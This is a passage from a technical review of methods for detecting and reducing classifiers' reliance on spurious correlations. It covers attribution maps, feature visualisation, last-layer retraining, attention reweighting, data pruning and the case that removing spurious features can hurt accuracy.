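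Other studies suggest that the effect depends on whether an explanation is informative and easy to understand. In a study reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), participants who received maps of generally eye-catching regions, unrelated to the model, predicted its decisions less accurately than those who received no explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five visualisation tools on biased models. The tools that people understood better led them to perceive more bias and trust the models less.

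### Information that people overlook

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations do contain information about unknown signals, even if people can't see it. They also object to the similarity measures. In a simulated test, the concern score hardly distinguished ideal attribution maps (0.991) from pure noise (0.996).

They instead trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation whether it came from a spurious model. For each signal (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 of each and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The divergence score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 50%.

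| Explanation | Simple flat shapes | Rendered 3D shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Extracted concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier recognised spurious models from attribution maps at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the signal and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would warn a person.

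The result doesn't contradict the study of 200 people, because the classifier, unlike the participants, had learned from many models already known to rely on the same signal. Someone checking a single model for an unknown bias has no such models to learn from. The two groups of models also trained on different data, so some differences in their explanations may not reflect reliance on the signal.

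### When the signal is missing from the image

More recent tests show that the choice of method matters when the image lacks the signal. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a model that learned to associate a white square in the corner with cars. The model classified 98.0% of images correctly with the square and 63.0% without it. The tests compared simple gradient maps with Grad-CAM maps, which are coarser and are made from a layer inside the network. With the square present, the strongest point lay on it in 96% of gradient maps and in every Grad-CAM map. With the square absent, the strongest point still lay in that corner in 56% of gradient maps and 92% of Grad-CAM maps.

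A bright but empty corner in the map could make someone suspicious. The map revealed the square because it always appeared in the same place. A watermark that moved from image to image might leave no such trace. The textbook also cautions that such maps help only people who know to check.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) finds the training images that most influenced a prediction and marks the important pixels in them. One model had learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A map of such a test image cannot mark the patch, because the image doesn't contain it, but the maps of the influential training images revealed it.

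Some newer methods train a separate network to produce the maps, which creates a problem similar to the decoder's. *Learn to Rank* (2026) retrained an image model with a small white circle on every picture of sunglasses. The mapping network had been trained using the original model, and its first map for the retrained model marked ordinary features of sunglasses. The circle stood out only after adjustment with the retrained model's own gradients, which took up to five rounds.

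### Pictures of what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to make one unit of a network respond as strongly as possible. For a two-branch model, someone might visualise each coordinate of z_c and check whether the images contain shapes or patches of colour.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) show in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's visualisation can be unrelated to how the unit responds to real photographs. They gave a trained network a small circuit that detects whether the input is a natural image or a visualisation and routes the two differently. A unit that responded to feathers in photographs could then produce a visualisation of a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

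Nobody is likely to add such a circuit to a debiasing model, so their test on an ordinary network is more relevant. In each layer, they compared the activity caused by a class's visualisation with the activity caused by photographs of that class. In the first two thirds of the layers, the two were about as dissimilar as the activity caused by photographs of different classes, and they became more similar only in later layers.

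The difficulty is partly mathematical, because knowing which image maximises a function is little help in predicting its output for other images. Suppose a unit's output is 1 for an image with a closed loop and 0.8 for an image with a large red area but no loop. A visualisation can reach the maximum with the loop alone, so it might contain no red even though the unit responds strongly to red images. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, knowing the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs cannot guarantee a better prediction for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint of those two outputs.

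### What are pictures good for?

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network rather than to confirm a claim about it. The same advice applies to the other visualisations, which can suggest biases nobody had thought of. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, describe two well-known cases in which one classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag and another recognised wolves by snow.

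Inspecting attribution maps one at a time is slow, and a shortcut may not appear in every map, so several methods combine many maps. SpRAy groups similar maps so that a person can inspect each group. When Delzer and Bender used it to label bias groups, it worked poorly on complex features and on very rare groups, which matter most in biased data. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises maps by labelled image regions and found shortcuts that had barely affected accuracy. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks them by importance and uses statistical tests to compare different models' rankings across a whole dataset.

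Researchers still have to test whether the model relies on a suspicious region. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses maps to choose regions, then tests whether intervening on them changes the model's performance. The same approach would work for the pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token. If a map highlights the corner of an X-ray, someone can erase the token and check whether the diagnosis changes.

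## Do simpler remedies work as well?

Splitting a representation requires a second encoder, extra loss terms and an assumption about which part is causal. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) argues that much of this is unnecessary because standard training already learns the causal features well. On this view, a biased network fails because its last layer gives the bias features too much weight.

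Ordinary networks trained on Waterbirds did much better on the worst group when tested on the same birds against a plain grey background. A network trained on the usual 95% aligned images scored 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. One trained only on aligned images went from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so the biased networks had learned almost as much about birds.

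A second test used Dominoes images, in which the bias feature is a handwritten zero or one in the top half. When every training image was aligned, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new linear classifier trained on their frozen representations with balanced data could still classify the causal half accurately when it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it showed a car or truck. Some of this success came from general visual features, since a linear classifier could also identify the clothing with 92.1% accuracy using representations from a network trained only to tell zeros from ones.

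### Retraining the last layer

The remedy, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train a network on all the biased data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Collect a small set of images in which every combination of label and bias value is equally common.
4. Train a new last layer on the representations of those images, with a penalty that pushes many weights to zero. Repeat this ten times with different balanced subsets and average the weights.

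On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7%, because the last step used only about 500 images to weigh 2,048 coordinates. Average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2% because the background no longer helped on ordinary images.

The balanced set came from the validation data, and building it required bias labels. Drawing it from the training data instead gave 90.2% on Waterbirds, even though each balanced subset was limited to 224 images because only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. On CelebA, using training data gave 80.7%, compared with 88.3% using validation data.

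The Waterbirds result also depended on pretraining. When the network started from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images, too few to learn good bird features from scratch. On the much larger CelebA dataset, the same procedure raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

### Does the gain come from balanced data?

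LaBonte and others reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues re-examined this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). They first suspected that long training pulls the vectors of each class's training images towards an average dominated by aligned samples. The vectors of unseen images would stay spread out, making them better for training a new last layer. Their measurements did not support this. Retraining helped a great deal when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but it did not improve on standard training when the balance was the same.

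The earlier gains came mainly from indirect balancing. In CelebA, for example, about 15% of the training images show blond people and 1% show blond men. Drawing equally from blond and non-blond people raises the share of blond men to about 3% without using gender labels. Another variant, automatic feature reweighting, gives each held-out image a weight proportional to exp(−γp), where p is the probability of the correct label under the original network and γ sets the strength, so images the network gets wrong count most. Like the difficulty weight, this works only if the network's errors fall mainly on images that conflict with the bias.

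Other tests have also found limits to last-layer retraining. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that on medical data it can help the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues say that the method needs no early stopping, but in *Corner Cases* (2025), a study of how objects' size and position affect image classifiers, the result depended on how long the original network had trained. However, *Out of Spuriousity* (Le, 2025) reports that a fully trained network contains a smaller subnetwork that uses only the causal features, which supports the view that standard training learns them.

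### What pooling mixes together

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, accept that standard training learns the causal features but argue that the last layer receives them too late. Many image networks end with a stack of feature maps, each of which records how strongly one detector responds at each position. Global average pooling then reduces each map to its average:

h_j = (1/N) Σ A_j(position),

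where A_j is the j-th map and N the number of positions. Suppose a map with four positions responds with 8 to a wing, 4 to water and 0 elsewhere. Its average is 3, the same as for a map that responds with 12 to water and has no wing. No choice of last-layer weights can tell the two apart from that number.

Deep Attention Reweighting replaces the average with a weighted sum, h_j = Σ a_j(position) · A_j(position). A small network called an attention module computes the weights a_j from the maps, separately for each image. After ordinary training, the method freezes the earlier layers and trains only this module and a new last layer, using 1,000 balanced images. In the example, a weight near zero on the water would leave only the response to the wing.

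Chew and Wang measured the mixing by replacing either the causal or the spurious half of a Dominoes image with the same half of another image and recording how much the output changed. The causal half accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in a standard network, 81.6% after last-layer retraining and 95.2% with the attention module. The figure was 95.6% in a network trained without any spurious correlation.

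The next table gives accuracy on conflicting samples for networks trained from scratch. SpuCo Animals and Spawrious pair animals with typical backgrounds, and UrbanCars pairs cars with typical backgrounds and nearby objects.

| Dataset | Standard | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | Deep Attention Reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
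| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

The attention module's gains over last-layer retraining were 1.2 to 4.0 points, and the smallest, on CelebA, was within the variation between runs. A variant that retrained the last convolutional layer had more adjustable weights but did worse than the attention module on SpuCo Animals, so extra capacity alone does not explain the gains there. On Colored MNIST, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the attention module did about as well as last-layer retraining.

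Chew and Wang also found that both methods worked better when the original network had been trained with a loss designed to produce better features. Learning a cleaner representation can therefore complement retraining the last layer.

### Weighting features by necessity and sufficiency

In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2024) try to find the useful features without a balanced set. They first fine-tune the language model BERT with a penalty on correlations between the coordinates (usually 128) of its final representation. They then freeze everything except the last layer and retrain it with a loss that scores each coordinate by its probability of necessity and sufficiency.

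This is the probability that the model would give the right label with the coordinate and a wrong one without it. Estimating it directly is difficult, but a theorem by Judea Pearl gives a lower bound:

PNS ≥ max(0, p₁ − p₀),

where p₁ is the probability of the correct label with the coordinate in place and p₀ the probability after setting it to zero. If removing a coordinate lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the bound is 0.6. If removal changes nothing, it is 0.

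The formula printed by Zhou and Zhu subtracts 1 − p₀, the probability of a wrong label, instead of p₀, which may be a misprint. It would reverse the ranking by giving the important coordinate 0.2 and the useless one 0.8. Even the correct score measures what the classifier uses, not what determines the label. If a classifier relies on negation words to detect contradictions, the coordinate for negation will score highly on biased data.

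Protection against the bias must therefore come mostly from a second part of the loss, which gives more weight to rare groups. Zhou and Zhu guess the groups by splitting each class by whether the first model classified the sample correctly, so they again assume that errors reveal the bias.

The parts of the method were tested on restaurant reviews rewritten in the style of Hemingway or Shakespeare, with style correlated with the rating. Worst-group accuracy was 85.0% with standard training and 86.6% with the correlation penalty alone. Adding either the causal score or the group weights to the penalty gave 87.0%, and using all three gave 88.7%. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so differences this small are uncertain.

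### Pruning a few training samples

In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) remove samples from the training set rather than modify the network. They drew a line through 100 images of one CIFAR-10 class, 0.2% of the training set, and tested the trained network on images of another class with the same line. When the 100 images were the easiest of their class to recognise, the network misclassified almost none of the test images, but when they were the hardest, it assigned almost all of the test images to the class that had the line in training. The network could already classify the easy images by their content, but the line greatly reduced its loss on the hard ones.

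The same pattern appeared on CelebA, where the label was gender and some men but no women in the training set wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses, about 1% of all training images, greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses. Removing the easiest 97% of the men with glasses did not help.

The difficulty weight gives hard samples more influence and pruning removes them, but the two methods apply to different cases. The weight suits a strong bias, where the hardest samples are mostly those that conflict with the bias. When the bias is weak, samples with the bias feature occur at every level of difficulty, and pruning the hardest samples of each class removes the most harmful ones without requiring knowledge of the bias.

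When the bias is strong, Mulchandani and Kim need bias labels to restrict pruning to the aligned groups. Fazla and Hashemi, discussing data subset selection in general, note that such labels are usually unavailable. The pruning also has to happen before training. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) found that networks that had already learned a spurious pattern kept it even after 70 more passes through the data without the samples containing it.

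### How do these remedies compare with separation?

The table gives published worst-group accuracy on two shared benchmarks. The last three rows show methods, described earlier, that separate or neutralise bias information in the representation.

| Method | Extra information used | Extra training | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | None | 74.9% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | Bias labels for the training set | None, but a different loss | 91.4% | 77.7% |
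| Last-layer retraining | Small balanced set | Last layer | 92.9% | 74.7% |
| Data pruning | Bias labels, if the bias is strong | Short run to rank samples | 90.9% | 75.9% |
| Necessity and sufficiency | First model's errors | Last layer | – | 75.2% |
| SupER | One word for the category, and CLIP | Decoder and two classifiers | 84.4% | – |
| D2CP | Concepts from a diffusion model | Two branches and a concept encoder | 90.8% | – |
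| NSF | Validation set without bias labels | Adjustment and last layer | 91.1% | 73.1% |

On Waterbirds, the simplest method has the highest score. But the scores are hard to compare because they come from different papers, whose standard networks scored between 64.9% and 75.0%, and because the methods used different information. Deep Attention Reweighting is not in the table because its published scores are averages over all the conflicting samples, not worst-group accuracy. Mulchandani and Kim call their results state of the art, but their table leaves out the version of last-layer retraining that scored 92.9% because it uses a held-out balanced set.

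There is no fair comparison between simpler remedies and the two-branch method with feature swapping. Kirichenko and colleagues, Chew and Wang, Zhou and Zhu, and Mulchandani and Kim did not test that method, and Lee and colleagues did not test swapping on Waterbirds or MultiNLI.

Colored MNIST is the closest thing to a shared benchmark for the two methods. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%, while swapping reached an average of 65.22% at the same ratio. However, Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested last-layer retraining, grouped the digits into five classes and used a convolutional network. They also had a validation set of several thousand randomly coloured digits, with far more conflicting images than Lee and colleagues had in training. A fair test would give both methods the same images.

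The need for balanced data may matter less than it seems, because nearly all methods use bias labels, at least to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also use it to improve the model. A two-branch method has a clear advantage only when the bias is unknown.

### Can removing a spurious feature do harm?

All these remedies assume that a model should rely less on spurious features. Earlier research had argued that removing them can lower accuracy if the causal features are too noisy to determine the label or if the removal damages the causal features. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that accuracy can drop even when neither is the case.

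In their smallest example, two causal features determine the target exactly, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so y = 2 and s = 1. Many linear models fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest weights:

- **Without s:** the model learns ŷ = 2z₁ and ignores z₂, which never varied.
- **With s:** the model learns ŷ = z₁ + s, because two weights of 1 have a smaller sum of squares than one weight of 2. Substituting for s gives ŷ = 2z₁ + αz₂.

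The true weight of z₂ is 2. If α = 2, the model with s is exactly right, and removing s makes it worse. If α = −2, the model with s is twice as wrong about z₂ as the model without it. In this example, removing s makes the model worse whenever α is between 0 and 4.

The general result covers noiseless linear models with fewer training examples than features. Let θ and β be the true weights of the target and the spurious feature, Π the projection onto directions that vary in the training data, and Σ the covariance of the test inputs. The model gives s the weight

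w = βᵀΠθ / (1 + βᵀΠβ).

With M = (I − Π)Σ(I − Π), which describes how the test data vary in unseen directions, removing s increases the error exactly when

- βᵀΠθ and βᵀMθ have the same sign, and
- |w| < 2|βᵀMθ| / βᵀMβ.

The spurious feature must relate to the target in the same way in unseen directions as in seen ones, and the model must not rely on it too heavily. Since Σ can differ between groups, removing the feature can help one group and harm another. Balancing the data so that s and y are unrelated doesn't guarantee that removal helps.

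Khani and Liang also trained small neural networks on 1,000 CelebA images to detect lipstick, with a label for earrings as an additional input.

| Group | With earrings label | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 95.0% | 84.1% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but the change by group ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 26. The groups that lost accuracy were those for which the correlation held. Removing one spurious feature can also make a network rely more on another. When the network could no longer use a hair-colour label, accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

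These experiments removed a label from the input, but the earrings were still visible in the photographs, so they don't directly test removing information from a representation. The effect also depends on scarce data, since on pairs of digits the gap between models with and without the spurious feature shrank as the training set grew. Khani and Liang recovered much of the lost accuracy by having the full model label 50,000 further images and training the reduced model on those labels too. This gave 83.2% accuracy on CelebA.

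A non-causal correlation may be stable enough to be useful. Bell and Wang give the example of the tides and the brightness of the night, which vary together because both depend on the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night, but the tide still helps predict how bright the night will be.

One reply to the objection is that a model can set the bias information aside without destroying it. In the two-branch method, the classifier trained with swapping learns to ignore z_b, but the method keeps that vector, so someone could train another classifier on both vectors for use where the correlation holds. Last-layer retraining offers the same option, since the frozen encoder keeps both kinds of feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained a last layer on a mixture of ordinary photographs and objects on random backgrounds, accuracy on random backgrounds improved and accuracy on ordinary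 photographs hardly fell. With either method, choosing the right classifier requires evidence from the setting where people will use the model.
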